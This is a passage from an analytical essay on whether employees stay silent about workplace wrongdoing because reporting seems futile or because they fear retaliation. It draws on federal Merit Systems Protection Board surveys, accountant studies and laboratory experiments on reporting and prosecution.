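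So about 23 percent of the answers are missing from one row. The likeliest place is "somewhat important", where 2.5 percent is far below the 23.8 percent of 1992 and out of line with the 26.9 percent who gave that answer in 2010 about keeping their identity confidential. If all the missing answers belong there, the true figure is about 25.6 percent:

| Answer in 2010 | Correction | Protection, as printed | Protection, corrected |
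|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 57.4% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Somewhat important | 32.6% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| Total important | 90.0% | 61.8% | 84.9% |

With this correction, the gap shrinks from 28 points to about five. The corrected figure is an inference, since the missing answers could belong in another category, but no other explanation fits the neighboring figures as well. The mistake seems to predate the chart, because the chart's 62 percent matches the faulty row. The Merit Systems Protection Board made smaller errors elsewhere in the report, such as giving the share of witnesses who told nobody in 2010 as both 34 and 35 percent.

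Protection is slightly ahead in the "very important" answers, 59.3 to 57.4 percent, and those answers don't depend on the correction. With more than 40,000 respondents, the difference is probably more than sampling error, but it is too small to matter in practice. On this question, federal employees cared about being safe roughly as much as getting results.

### Two kinds of futility and ten kinds of fear

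In 2010 the Board also asked employees to imagine observing wrongdoing "tomorrow" and to say how far each of 21 considerations would factor into their decision to report it. The apparent misprint doesn't affect these answers. Fifty-four percent said a belief that nothing *would* be done to stop the wrongdoing would factor in to some or a great extent, and 41 percent said the same of a belief that nothing *could* be done. The figure was 37 percent for concern about suspension, demotion or dismissal, and 39 percent for concern about some other form of retaliation.

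In 2010, as in 1992, more employees worried about their agency's willingness to act than about its ability to, but the gap was 13 points rather than 49. The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. Silent witnesses in 1992 who ticked "would" had usually settled on an explanation for a particular case, while employees in 2010 could say that both beliefs would matter without holding either. The 41 percent would take powerlessness into account if they came across it, but they may have thought their own agency was fully able to act.

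The comparison with fear is unclear because the Board divided fear among several considerations. Ten of the 21 concern what might happen to the person who reports. Besides dismissal and other retaliation, they include damage to relations with co-workers (41 percent), a worse performance appraisal (36 percent), seeming disloyal (32 percent) and losing a chance of promotion (31 percent). An employee who worries mainly about her appraisal and a colleague who worries mainly about his friends in the office both fear the consequences of reporting, but they are counted in different percentages. The Board did not publish the share of employees with at least one of these ten concerns, which must be at least 41 percent and could easily be above the 54 percent for futility.

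The 1992 list also doesn't show how many silent witnesses gave at least one reason involving fear. Among silent witnesses, 33 percent were afraid of retaliation at work, 28 percent thought reporting too great a risk, and 20 percent feared that someone would disclose their identity. The total could be as low as a third, if the same people ticked all three, or high enough to make fear more common than futility, if there was little overlap. Some overlap is almost certain because the three statements are so similar, but the possible range is still very wide.

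In the Cornell National Social Survey, as the management researchers James Detert and Ethan Burris describe it, 26 percent of respondents held back because they thought speaking up was futile, and 20 percent because they were afraid. Futility's lead over fear was much larger in the federal surveys of silent witnesses. One might expect the opposite, since the Cornell figures cover speaking up at work more generally, where the subject may be a clumsy procedure rather than a crime. This mismatch is a reason to distrust any single estimate of the gap.

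Fear was clearly the top reason for silence among the business students in Whiteside and Barclay's experiments. This may be partly because the students hadn't spent years having their complaints ignored. A new employee can easily imagine an angry boss, but probably needs some experience of an organization to believe that it never fixes anything.

### What people imagine and what they remember

Only 11 percent of the employees surveyed in 2010 had seen any wrongdoing in the past year, so most answered the question about 21 considerations without a real case in mind. Comparing their answers with those of the silent witnesses of 1992 gives some idea of how imagined decisions differ from real ones:

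| Consideration | Would affect decision, 2010 | Reason for silence, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough proof or evidence | 74% | 15% |
| Not serious enough | 58% | 6% |
| Nothing would be done | 54% | 59% |
| Nothing could be done | 41% | 10% |
| Retaliation | 39% (other than dismissal, suspension or demotion) | 33% |

The surveys were 18 years apart and their questions differ, so small differences between the columns mean little, but the drop in the first two rows is too big to dismiss. Employees who imagine making a report worry most about whether they could prove it, which is the first of the four beliefs that a correction depends on. Few silent witnesses gave that worry as their reason. This may be partly because people who doubt what they saw don't count themselves as witnesses. A clerk who notices an odd invoice and decides it is probably innocent will answer that she has seen nothing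 illegal, so the Board will not ask why she kept quiet.

Silent witnesses were therefore already fairly sure that something was wrong. They mostly did not doubt the evidence, but they still had doubts about whoever would receive a report. This makes futility look like a more dominant reason for silence than it would if the surveys could include everyone who suspected something and let it go.

People may also work out their reasons for staying silent afterwards. An inspector who sees his supervisor sign a false safety certificate may say nothing simply because he is startled, or because the supervisor is a friend. By the time he fills in a questionnaire eight months later, he may know that the supervisor kept his job. "Nothing would have been done" then seems obviously true, although he never considered it at the time. The Merit Systems Protection Board warned that its survey would contain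 some "self-serving recollections", but argued that beliefs can influence what employees do whether or not they are accurate. However, a belief that someone adopts months later can't have caused the original silence, though it might discourage that person from reporting something in the future.

In the 1980 results, most of the employees who chose the two best incentives had seen no wrongdoing that year or had reported what they saw, so they had no recent silence to excuse. They still chose correction far more often than protection. Self-justification therefore can't be the only reason employees cite futility so often in surveys.

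### Is futility the more respectable excuse?

Futility is a more flattering explanation for silence than fear because it blames the organization. This applies to imagined decisions as much as to real ones. Someone who wants to see herself as public-spirited will say she cares most about fixing the problem, even if she has never witnessed one. Anonymous questionnaires reduce the need to impress others but don't remove the wish to think well of oneself.

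Several of the Board's results suggest that employees are more afraid than their stated reasons imply. In 1980, only 19 percent of silent witnesses across all 15 agencies said that reporting was too great a risk. Yet 43 percent of all respondents lacked confidence that their supervisor would not take action against them for reporting through official channels, and another 13 percent weren't sure. In the 2010 survey, fewer than 40 percent of employees said on either of two direct questions that retaliation would affect their decision, but 80 percent said it would be important to be able to report without disclosing their identity. Some of them may have wanted anonymity to avoid awkwardness with colleagues, but that is also a personal consequence of reporting, and people may find it easier to ask for privacy than to say they are frightened.

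Employees' behavior in 1983 is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board found that 42 percent of witnesses with at least 30 years of service had reported what they saw, while no group with shorter service exceeded 31 percent. Many of the longest-serving employees could have retired on a pension, so the Board thought it plausible that they had less to fear. But they may also have had more senior jobs, and in 1980, 72 percent of the most senior executives knew where to report wrongdoing, compared with 32 percent of employees in the lowest grades. Executives may also expect people to listen to them. The higher reporting rate could come from lower risk, better knowledge, greater perceived efficacy or a mixture of them.

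A 1992 result from the Merit Systems Protection Board is evidence against the idea that fear is the main obstacle to reporting. The Board asked witnesses how much their legal rights would help them if someone retaliated. Those who thought their rights would help were generally no more likely to have reported than those who did not, except for a group who had considerable faith in their rights and also knew them very well. If fear of retaliation kept most silent witnesses quiet, faith in legal protection should have made more difference. However, people who believe a tribunal would eventually give them their job back may still fear the years they could spend waiting for it.

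Employees who thought reporting was futile or feared reprisal had some basis for it in what happened to people who reported. In 1980, 43 percent of employees who had reported to someone in their immediate work group said the problem was not resolved at all, and another 8 percent said it was still under review but did not expect a resolution. About 20 percent of identified reporters that year said they had suffered reprisal or been threatened with it. That figure was 37 percent in 1992 and about the same in 2010. These are the reporters' own judgments, and someone whose complaint led nowhere may be more likely to see a bad appraisal as reprisal.

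Fear may have grown since the 2010 survey, so the balance between futility and fear found then may no longer hold. In a 2016 survey of 14,000 federal employees, the share who perceived reprisal for whistleblowing was nearly double the 8.1 percent of 2010, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Growing number of federal employees report increase in discrimination and whistleblower reprisals* (2019).

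The Board asked only silent witnesses why they had acted as they did, so even honest answers could not show whether expecting nothing to be done made people less likely to report. Suppose 59 percent of the silent witnesses expected nothing to be done. If 59 percent of the witnesses who reported had expected the same, the belief would be very common but would not explain who spoke up. If only 20 percent of those who reported had expected it, the belief would look like a major cause. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure the same expectations in both groups, preferably before anyone decides whether to report.

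## Studies that link expectations to actual reporting

People who think speaking up makes a difference do speak up more. The evidence is fairly strong for everyday voice, such as suggesting a better rota or pointing out a confusing form, and much weaker for whistleblowing. Most whistleblowing studies measure what people say they would do. The largest comparison of real whistleblowers with silent witnesses left the survey's questions about futility out of its main results.

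### Everyday voice and silence

Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, combined earlier studies in a meta-analysis and then surveyed employees repeatedly over six months. They studied psychological safety and perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will change something. Perceived impact is close to perceived efficacy, but it covers making suggestions as well as reporting wrongdoing. According to Psych Safety's summary, also titled *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, the meta-analysis drew on 162 papers, with more than 50,000 respondents on voice but only about 12,500 on silence.

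The correlation between voice and silence was −0.15, on a scale where −1 would mean they were perfect opposites and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Squaring it shows that only about 2 percent of the differences in one go along with differences in the other, so a manager who knows which employees speak up most knows very little about which ones are holding something back.

This result is possible because the studies add up behavior across many issues. An employee either raises a particular issue or doesn't, but over a month, an observant nurse might raise five problems on her ward and keep four others to herself, while a less observant colleague notices only one and raises it. The observant nurse would then score higher on both voice and silence.

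Sherf and colleagues explain the independence with a theory that people have one system for pursuing rewards and another for avoiding threats. Voice belongs mainly to the first, since its purpose is to bring about something better. Silence belongs mainly to the second, since its purpose is to stay out of trouble. The theory predicts that perceived impact should matter more for voice and psychological safety more for silence. Psych Safety gives these shares of the explained variance:

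| Behavior | Perceived impact | Psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 67% | 28% |
| Silence | 11% | 85% |

Variance measures how much people differ, here in how often they speak up or how much they withhold. People's beliefs "explain" some of the variance if they help predict those differences. The percentages in the table divide up only the explained part. Suppose all the predictors together explained 20 percent of the variance in voice (an invented figure). Perceived impact would then explain 67 percent of that 20 percent, or about 13 percent of the total. The other 80 percent of the variance would come from things the researchers did not measure, such as how many problems people noticed or how talkative they are.

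The word "explained" also refers to prediction, not cause. If tall employees happened to speak up more, height would explain some of the variance in voice, even if being tall did not cause them to speak up.

A later meta-analysis, *When is silence golden*, found a similar division across 168 samples and 63,134 employees. Psychological safety accounted for much of the explained variance in silence, while beliefs and conditions that encourage people to pursue goals accounted for much of the explained variance in voice. The paper's example of these beliefs and conditions is autonomy, which is only distantly related to perceived impact. The two meta-analyses also probably share many underlying studies, so the second adds less confirmation than its size suggests.

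The 11 percent for silence seems to clash with the federal surveys, in which silent witnesses gave futility as a reason more often than any other, partly because the studies measured silence differently. The Merit Systems Protection Board counted witnesses as silent if they did not report one particular matter. Sherf and colleagues compared how much employees withhold overall. A clerk who has given up on his employer may stop thinking about improvements, and will then have little to say and little to withhold. He is silent because speaking up seems futile, but he may not score high on a silence scale.

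A single total for silence can also hide differences between its kinds. Moniz, Caldeira and Silva (2025) surveyed 486 employees and distinguished five kinds of silence, including defensive silence and "ineffectual" silence, in which people see no use in speaking. If most silence is defensive, perceived impact will explain little of the total, even if it explains ineffectual silence very well.

### Why a grave wrong may not follow the same pattern

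An employee deciding whether to report a fraud either speaks up or stays silent about that one issue, so anything that makes silence less likely makes a report more likely. The table is therefore not evidence that whistleblowing depends on perceived impact and hardly at all on safety.

The share of reporting that each belief explains also depends on how much that belief varies among the people in the study. In an office where nobody has ever suffered for suggesting a new filing system, almost everyone feels safe doing so, so differences in perceived safety cannot explain who does. Reporting a fraud, however, could end one employee's career but do no harm to a colleague who retires next month. Because the harm people expect from whistleblowing varies so much more than the harm they expect from everyday suggestions, it could easily explain a larger share of who reports wrongdoing than of who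 makes suggestions.

There is some evidence on the other side. Researchers sometimes treat warnings about problems as defensive voice, because they are meant to prevent harm. Psych Safety reports that Sherf and colleagues disagreed, arguing that people who raise warnings take a personal risk to protect the group, and that their data supported this view. If people are more likely to warn about ordinary problems when they think they can have an impact, as they are with suggestions, the same may be true of reporting serious wrongdoing. However, telling a regulator that delivery records are false is very different from warning that a delivery will be late.

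### Accountants who knew of fraud

The Principled Response Model deals more directly with whistleblowing. Casal (1992) developed it in *Antecedents of employee responses to organizational wrongdoing*, drawing on Graham's account of principled dissent, Hirschman's account of exit and voice, and research on why people quit. The model predicts whether employees who know of wrongdoing will report it and whether they will leave, based on how harmful the wrongdoing is, what they expect to follow from a report, how responsible they feel, and how committed they are to the organization.

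In December 1988, the National Association of Accountants sent Casal's questionnaire to 3,000 randomly chosen members who worked for private companies in the United States. A fifth replied, and 240 of them knew of an unresolved fraud, such as overstated revenue. These 240 considered six possible recipients of a report: their superiors, an internal auditor, an audit committee, an outside auditor, government agencies and the news media. For each recipient, they said how far they thought a report would resolve the problem, what they thought would happen to them personally, and how likely they were to make one.

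The table shows how closely the accountants' expectations followed their intentions. The first two rows cover their plans if they stayed with the company, and each uses expectations about the same kind of recipient. The last row uses expectations about internal reports.

| Intention | Correlation with expected effectiveness | Correlation with expected retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Report inside the company | 0.19 | −0.16 |
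| Report outside the company | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Leave the company | −0.34 | 0.31 |

Casal concluded that expected effectiveness mattered more than expected retaliation. That conclusion rests mainly on the results for the decision to leave, which expected retaliation no longer predicted once the analysis accounted for expected effectiveness and commitment. For internal reports, the two expectations were about equally important. Each extra point of expected effectiveness multiplied the odds of intending to report by about 1.5, while each extra point of expected retaliation reduced them by about a fifth. But the accountants' answers about retaliation were spread almost twice as widely as their answers about effectiveness, so a typical difference in expected effectiveness raised the odds by a factor of about 1.3, and a typical difference in expected retaliation lowered them by a factor of about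 1.4.

Expected effectiveness did not predict whether accountants intended to report outside the company. Casal's explanation was that so few intended to do so that there was little variation to explain. This can't be the whole reason, because expected retaliation did predict the same intention. The accountants also disagreed about the effectiveness of outside reports nearly as much as they did about internal ones. Averaging the answers for an auditor, a government agency and a newspaper may also have hidden the effect. An accountant who expects a report to a government agency to be very effective and one to a newspaper to be useless gets a middling score, although she may be ready to write to the agency.

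None of these relationships is strong. The model correctly classified 61 percent of the accountants' intentions about internal reporting, compared with 51 percent for guessing that nobody would report. It identified none of the 40 who intended to report outside the company if they stayed.

Casal's sampling may have weakened the results. For fraud against the company, such as embezzlement, an accountant qualified only if somebody had reported the fraud and the company had not resolved it. This excluded accountants whose companies had dealt with embezzlement properly, unless they also knew of another unresolved fraud. The remaining accountants had more reason than most to expect little from a report, and the effect of high expectations is hard to detect in a group where fewer people have them.

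One of Casal's findings contradicts Near and Miceli's prediction that a more serious wrong would raise perceived efficacy. The more money was involved, the less effective the accountants thought an internal report would be (a correlation of −0.19) and the more retaliation they expected (0.20). This would make sense if large frauds are more likely than petty thefts to involve powerful people, such as a finance director who approved inflated revenue.

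Casal and Bogui (2008), in *Predictors of responses to organizational wrongdoing*, analyzed a survey of 330 management accountants. The intention to stay and report was stronger among those who expected reporting to be effective and those whose job included reporting, and weaker among those who expected retaliation. The first two factors also predicted a stronger intention to leave and then report, but expected retaliation did not predict that intention. This fits the decision rule, since a company has less power to punish someone who has already left. The study is not fully independent of the first, because both have the same lead author and cover the same profession.

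Casal described his findings on expected consequences as consistent with Miceli and Near's research, including their 1985 work on federal employees. He also cited their later writing, which suggests that the effectiveness of reporting matters more than its drawbacks. These older federal analyses are useful because they cover people who had actually seen wrongdoing and either reported it or didn't. Their weakness, which later analyses share, is that the employees described their beliefs after making that decision.

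### Intentions and acts

The accountants in Casal's study knew of real frauds, but the study measured only what they intended to do. This is normal in the field. Of the 217 studies that Nicholls and colleagues reviewed, 54 percent used imaginary cases and 32 percent surveyed people's general views. Only 30 studies, or 14 percent, concerned past events.

Very few of the 217 studies examined futility directly. Nicholls and colleagues list two findings under outcome expectancies: Casal and Bogui's on effectiveness, and another study's finding that people were more willing to report if they expected the organization to act. By comparison, 19 studies examined personal responsibility, 15 personal costs, and 14 the severity of the wrong. Other studies may have measured perceived efficacy under a different name. In 16 studies, people who trusted their organization or its managers were more willing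 to report, and part of trusting a manager is expecting her to do something about a problem. But trust also includes the belief that she won't retaliate, so these studies cannot separate perceived futility from fear of retaliation.

Intentions are a poor substitute for acts partly because people overestimate their own courage. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, cite an experiment by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and van Lange in which only 9.4 percent of participants blew the whistle when they had the chance. Intentions can also mislead researchers about which beliefs matter most, because predictors of intentions do not always predict acts, a point for which Dungan and colleagues cite a 2005 meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran. Sometimes the relationship reverses. People with high scores on tests of moral reasoning were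 more likely to say they would report an imaginary wrong, but less likely to report wrongdoing in a field experiment.

Dungan and colleagues had data on both intentions and acts. They used the Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey and compared 1,764 whistleblowers with 1,312 witnesses who had told nobody. They excluded people who had told only friends, family, co-workers or some unnamed other party. They reduced the survey's many questions to 14 factors, each an average of several related answers, and tested how well each factor predicted reporting when the other 13 stayed the same. Witnesses had also rated how likely they would be to report various kinds of wrongdoer in future. Several factors predicted one outcome and not the other:

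| Factor | Intention to report | Actual report |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | More likely | More likely |
| Knowing what oversight agencies do | More likely | More likely |
| Loyalty | Less likely | Less likely |
| Fear of reprisal | Less likely | No clear link |
| Caring about rewards and promotion | More likely | No clear link |
| Doubts about proof or seriousness | No clear link | Less likely |
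| Wanting anonymity and protection | No clear link | Less likely |
| Thinking the organization fair | No clear link | More likely |

The accountants' intentions suggest that fear of reprisal matters and that doubts about the evidence do not, while the reports suggest the opposite. There is no particular reason to think that perceived efficacy is exempt from this problem, so its effect on the accountants' intentions could be larger or smaller than its effect on what they eventually did.

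In 1992, few witnesses who stayed silent gave a lack of proof as a reason. In 2010, however, witnesses who attached more weight to proof and seriousness were less likely to have reported. People may be unaware of some of what holds them back, or may find it easier to criticize the recipient of a report than their own evidence.

### Whistleblowers and silent witnesses compared

The best evidence against a large role for expected results is that moral concerns predicted reporting better than anything else in Dungan and colleagues' analysis. The strongest was concern for others, which they measured with statements such as that making a difference in society means more than personal achievement. Each point on its five-point scale multiplied the odds of having reported by 1.32. About 57 percent of the witnesses in the comparison had reported, so one more point would raise a typical witness's chance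 of reporting to about 64 percent. Each point of loyalty reduced the odds by about 12 percent. The fairness of the organization and knowledge of oversight agencies also mattered, but less than concern for others.

The main results do not show whether futility keeps witnesses silent, so they cannot establish that conscience matters but expected results do not. None of the 14 factors contains either of the survey's two questions about futility. Dungan and colleagues started with 147 questions, including the survey's whistleblowing questions, and kept only factors made up of at least three closely related questions. The two futility questions could not form a factor alone, and neither ended up in a factor with others.

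The nearest substitute is the organizational efficiency factor, which includes a question on whether the organization deals effectively with poor performers. It had no clear link with reporting. This is weak evidence against a link between perceived efficacy and reporting, because the factor's other two questions are about cutting unnecessary jobs and using staff well. An agency can use its staff poorly and still have an inspector general who handles reports very well.

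Concern for others could also lead people to report because of the results they expect. In the decision rule, caring about the victims raises both V, the value of stopping the wrong, and E, the benefit of having done one's duty. If concern worked mainly through V, it should matter most among people who think a report would succeed, because the rule multiplies V by the chance of success. Dungan and colleagues tested whether concern for others predicted reporting more strongly among employees who thought their organization fair, and found no sign that it did. This seems to support the explanation through duty. But an organization's fairness in hiring and promotion is a crude guide to whether it corrects wrongdoing, so a test using the futility questions would be much more informative.

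The loyalty factor may partly measure fear. Its questions cover concern about relations with co-workers and about seeming disloyal, which could reflect devotion to colleagues or worry about being shunned by them. Loyalty and fear of reprisal had a correlation of 0.67, the highest of any two factors, which makes it hard to separate their links with reporting. Witnesses who cared more about anonymity and protection were also less likely to have reported. Fear may therefore have mattered more than the lack of a link between the "fear of reprisal" factor and reporting suggests.

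Beliefs about the organization mattered more in the choice of channel. Among the whistleblowers, 1,405 had reported only internally and 359 had reported externally. Three-quarters of those 359 had also reported internally. Employees who thought their organization was fair, or who said it had taught them about reporting, were more likely to have reported only internally. Moral concerns had no clear link with the choice. These results are compatible with Near and Miceli's expectation that people report externally when internal reporting looks ineffective, but some people may have come to think their organization was unfair after it rejected their complaint.

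Dungan and colleagues recognized that employees might have described themselves as public-spirited to justify what they had already done. This risk is considerable because one of the statements used to measure concern for others is about defending people's rights even at the price of ridicule, and someone who has already reported her boss will find that easy to agree with. They therefore ran a second study, in which 150 online workers answered one question for each factor before learning that the subject was whistleblowing. Only concern for others and loyalty predicted willingness to report.

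This avoided the problem of hindsight but meant returning to hypothetical cases. The study was also so small that it could have missed modest effects, and again none of the factors included futility.

The online workers also judged how important each of the 14 factors would be to other people at their organization. They ranked protection, fear and the organization's fairness highest, concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh. If people misjudge why their colleagues report, they may also misjudge their own reasons. This is another reason to be cautious about the accounts of the witnesses who told the Merit Systems Protection Board that they had expected nothing to be done.

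According to Dungan and colleagues, only two earlier papers had used the 2010 survey to study what predicts whistleblowing. One covered only imagined decisions, and the other focused on fear, the seriousness of the wrong and the motivation to serve the public. Anyone with the data could compare how the 1,764 whistleblowers and the 1,312 silent witnesses answered the two futility questions. The result would be more direct than most existing evidence, although it could still be misleading.

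### What a correlation leaves open

Reporting can change what a person expects from reports. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 witnesses, half expect a report to work. Of these hopeful witnesses, 70 percent report, compared with 30 percent of the doubtful ones, so the belief more than doubles the chance of a report. When they decide, 30 percent of those who report are doubtful, compared with 70 percent of those who stay silent. The agency then ignores half of the reports from hopeful witnesses, and those 175 people lose their faith in reporting. In a survey at the end of the year, 65 percent of the whistleblowers and 70 percent of the silent witnesses would expect nothing to be done, so the belief would look almost irrelevant even though it had a large effect on who reported.

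The bias can also exaggerate how much expectations affect reporting. If the agency corrects most of the wrongs, people who doubted that reporting would help but reported out of duty will become hopeful, and researchers will conclude that hope made them report. Witnesses who stayed silent and later persuaded themselves that a report would have been useless add to the exaggeration. Nobody can tell from a single survey which distortion is larger.

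Sherf and colleagues surveyed the same employees repeatedly over six months to see whether beliefs predicted later behavior and whether behavior predicted later beliefs. Psych Safety reports that beliefs predicted later behavior but not the reverse, and describes reverse causation as ruled out. That is slightly too strong, since a study can fail to detect an effect that exists. The finding also applies best to ordinary voice. An employee may learn little new about her employer from a month of making small suggestions, but one ignored report of fraud could permanently change her opinion.

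A second difficulty is that most studies measure both the belief and the behavior by asking the same person in the same questionnaire. An employee in a good mood may say both that her managers listen and that she often speaks up. Other people like to appear consistent, or tend to agree with any statement. All of these tendencies can produce correlations between answers even if the belief has no effect on behavior. The problem is especially hard to avoid in studies of silence, because a supervisor can judge how often someone speaks up, but only the employee knows what she withheld. The accountants in Casal's study rated effectiveness, retaliation and their own intentions for the same list of six recipients, which made it easy to repeat a pattern of answers. The correlations were still small, and the true ones may be smaller.

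A third factor may also produce both the belief and the report. A senior manager expects people to listen to her, and she also has more evidence, more protection and perhaps a duty to report. Among Casal's accountants, those with more responsibility for raising such questions thought internal reports more effective (a correlation of 0.29) and were more likely to intend to make one (0.21). Once Casal took expected effectiveness and retaliation into account, responsibility no longer predicted intentions, which suggests that the expectations did not simply reflect the accountants' jobs. Differences between organizations could also explain the link. A well-run company corrects mistakes, trains its staff to report and hires conscientious people, and its employees may report more for all of these reasons while also expecting results.

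Researchers can measure some of these other causes and adjust for them, but they can't adjust for causes they haven't thought to measure. According to Psych Safety, a further study by Sherf and colleagues, reported in an appendix, found the same pattern after adjusting for people's general tendency to pursue rewards or avoid threats. This makes it less likely that perceived impact merely reflects an optimistic temperament.

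Surveys of current staff also miss the people who have left. The accountants who expected least from an internal report were the most likely to be planning to leave, and the odds of planning to leave fell by about 60 percent with each extra point of expected effectiveness. If they left, a survey a year later would include fewer silent witnesses who had thought reporting was useless. That belief would then seem less common than it was, and the comparison between those who reported and those who didn't would leave out some of the most informative people.

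A better study would measure employees' expectations first, then record which employees later witnessed wrongdoing and what they did. It would have to be large, because only about one employee in ten in the 2010 survey had witnessed wrongdoing in the past year. To follow 1,000 witnesses, researchers would need to survey roughly 10,000 employees and contact them again twelve months later. The Merit Systems Protection Board has surveyed four times that number at once, so a study of this size is feasible, but employees would have to trust the researchers enough to let them link the two sets of answers. Even then, hopeful and doubtful employees would differ in other ways. To remove those differences, researchers would have to change employees' expectations by randomly assigning them different information about whoever handles reports.

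## Experiments and reporting records: what follows when reports are acted on or ignored

People report more when they can see that reports have consequences. Researchers have found this among auditors considering a hypothetical case, students playing for money, and residents of Kampala texting the city about uncollected waste. The researchers controlled what followed a report in each setting, so the results are easier to interpret than a correlation between employees' beliefs and their behavior. But nobody in these experiments risked a career by reporting, and some of the effects were small or appeared in only part of the sample.

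### A firm's record with earlier reports

Taylor and Curtis (2013), in *Whistleblowing in audit firms*, asked 106 senior-level auditors how likely they would be to report a colleague's unethical behavior. They examined whether the answer depended on the colleague being a peer or a superior, and on how strongly the firm had responded in the past. The auditors were more willing to report peers than superiors, but a strong past response made them more willing to report a superior.

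This fits the decision rule. An auditor may assume that even a lax firm will discipline a junior who invents test results, but doubt that it will discipline a partner who brings in a large client. She therefore learns most from the firm's record when the wrongdoer is powerful. But the record may also affect how safe she feels, because a partner who has lost his job can't give her a bad appraisal. The experiment can't separate these two effects. Promising anonymity to half of the auditors would help, because if the record works mainly by reducing fear, it should matter less to those who were promised anonymity.

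An earlier study, *Whistleblowing in public accounting* (Curtis and Taylor, 2009), measured auditors' trust instead of varying the firm's record. Auditors who trusted their firm to investigate and act on a report were more likely to say they would make one. This could be because conscientious people are both trusting and willing to report, though the 2013 result makes that less likely to be the whole explanation.

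Both studies measured intentions, which can differ greatly from what people do. In *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo had an experimenter make an unethical request to 149 participants. Of these, 77 percent complied, 14 percent refused and only about 9 percent blew the whistle, but most students who just read about the situation predicted that they would report it.

People may exaggerate how often they would report and still be right about what would make them more likely to report. Suppose 60 percent of auditors say they would report a superior at a firm with a strong record of acting on reports, and 40 percent say they would at a firm with a weak one. If the true figures were 9 and 6 percent, a strong record would still make reporting 50 percent more likely, but only three more auditors in a hundred would report.

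### Reports that cost the wrongdoer little or a lot

In a laboratory experiment in Jena and Munich, students played a ten-round game for real money in fixed groups of three. Each round, players chose between a safe option worth 100 units and a risky one worth 150. Every risky choice carried a 0.3 percent chance of wiping out the whole group's earnings at the end of the game, much as one employee's bribery could ruin a company. Group members saw who had taken the risk and could pay 10 units to report that player anonymously. The penalty that followed a report was either mild and uncertain or harsh and certain.

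Under the mild penalty, a reported player had a 50 percent chance of losing the 50-unit bonus for that round. The researchers based this probability on company surveys in which only 35 to 45 percent of employees worldwide believed their firms had penalized anyone for breaking standards of conduct. Under the harsh penalty, a report always cut the player's earnings for the round to 25 units.

| Result | Mild, uncertain penalty | Harsh, certain penalty |
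|---|---|---|
| Cost of making a report | 10 units | 10 units |
| Average loss to a reported player | 25 units | 125 units |
| Risky choices, as a share of all choices | 56% | 7% |
| Risky choices that somebody reported | 11% | 43% |

Reporting cost the same in both versions and exposed nobody to revenge, so fear can't explain the difference. Players under the mild penalty also had good reason to think reporting was futile, because those who were reported took the risk again in the next round 81 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for those who weren't. A few students told the researchers afterwards that they hadn't reported anyone because a report did not reduce the group's chance of losing everything. That was true of risks already taken, but a penalty that deterred future ones would have protected the group.

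Some of the increase may have other causes. Under the mild penalty, more than half of all choices were risky, so many players who could have reported somebody were taking the same risk and may have felt hypocritical. Few players were in that position under the harsh penalty. The researchers also ran the harsh version separately, with 60 students in Jena, and changed the severity and the certainty of the penalty together. The experiment therefore does not show whether it matters more that witnesses doubt managers will act at all or that they expect only a token reprimand.

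Misconduct was more common with the mild reporting system than with no reporting system. Under the mild penalty, 56 percent of choices were risky, compared with 42 percent when players could not report and risk-takers always kept the bonus. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the difference is real, players may have felt that accepting the small penalty entitled them to take the risk. In that case, a company that opens a hotline and then does little with the calls could end up with more misconduct than before.

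### How protection can make reports less credible

In the Jena and Munich experiment, the computer applied the penalties. A human recipient has to decide whether a report deserves an investigation, and may become more skeptical as more people report. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider ran an experiment with 600 students at the University of Hamburg, some of whom played the recipient.

Each round had four players: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor, and a third party who lost money if the employer misbehaved. The employer first decided whether to misbehave. The employee knew what the employer had chosen and could report misconduct, truthfully or not. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report and decided whether to investigate. In most versions, an investigation always revealed the truth. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee.

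Half of the employees were unproductive, and employers earned more by replacing them. Without protection, these employees expected to lose their jobs whatever they did. If the rules protected everyone who made a report, an unproductive employee could keep her job by inventing an accusation.

Compared with ignoring a report, investigating it left a prosecutor 10 points better off if the report was true and 20 points worse off if it was false. Investigating therefore left prosecutors better off on average only if more than two-thirds of reports were true. The share of true reports was 71 percent without protection but fell to 58 percent when every report brought protection.

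| Result | No protection | Protection for every report | Protection only if the prosecutor finds misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Unproductive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Productive employees who made false reports | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Unproductive employees who made false reports | 23% | 81% | 19% |
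| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |
| Productive employees' cases of misconduct both reported and investigated | 60% | 58% | 63% |
| Unproductive employees' cases of misconduct both reported and investigated | 71% | 63% | 73% |

The last two rows show the chance of a true report multiplied by the chance that a prosecutor investigated it. Protecting everyone who reported made employees much more willing to report real misconduct, but it didn't make misconduct more likely to lead to an investigation, because prosecutors ignored more than a third of the reports. Employers misbehaved no less than without protection.

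Prosecutors also became more skeptical with experience. When every report brought protection, they investigated 73 percent of reports in the first ten rounds, 65 percent in the next ten and 57 percent in the last ten. Over the same period, the share of unproductive employees who made false reports when there was no misconduct rose from 77 to 90 percent. Some prosecutors kept investigating anyway, probably out of concern for the victims. Prosecutors who gave away half the money in a separate sharing game were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate a report than those who kept it all.

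Employees still reported nearly all real misconduct in this version, even though prosecutors ignored many of their reports. Follow-up may still matter to witnesses, because a report here cost nothing and guaranteed protection, so an employee had little reason to stay silent even if she expected no investigation. If reporting had been costly, the prosecutors' growing skepticism would probably have driven some honest employees away.

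When employees were protected only if the prosecutor found misconduct, most of the false reports disappeared. The published rates imply that about three-quarters of the reports under this rule were true, slightly more than without protection. Yet prosecutors investigated only 79 percent of the reports, compared with 93 percent without protection. They seem to have distrusted reports from protected employees more than the evidence justified. A real office that has dealt with many false reports might also remain skeptical for some time after reports become more accurate.

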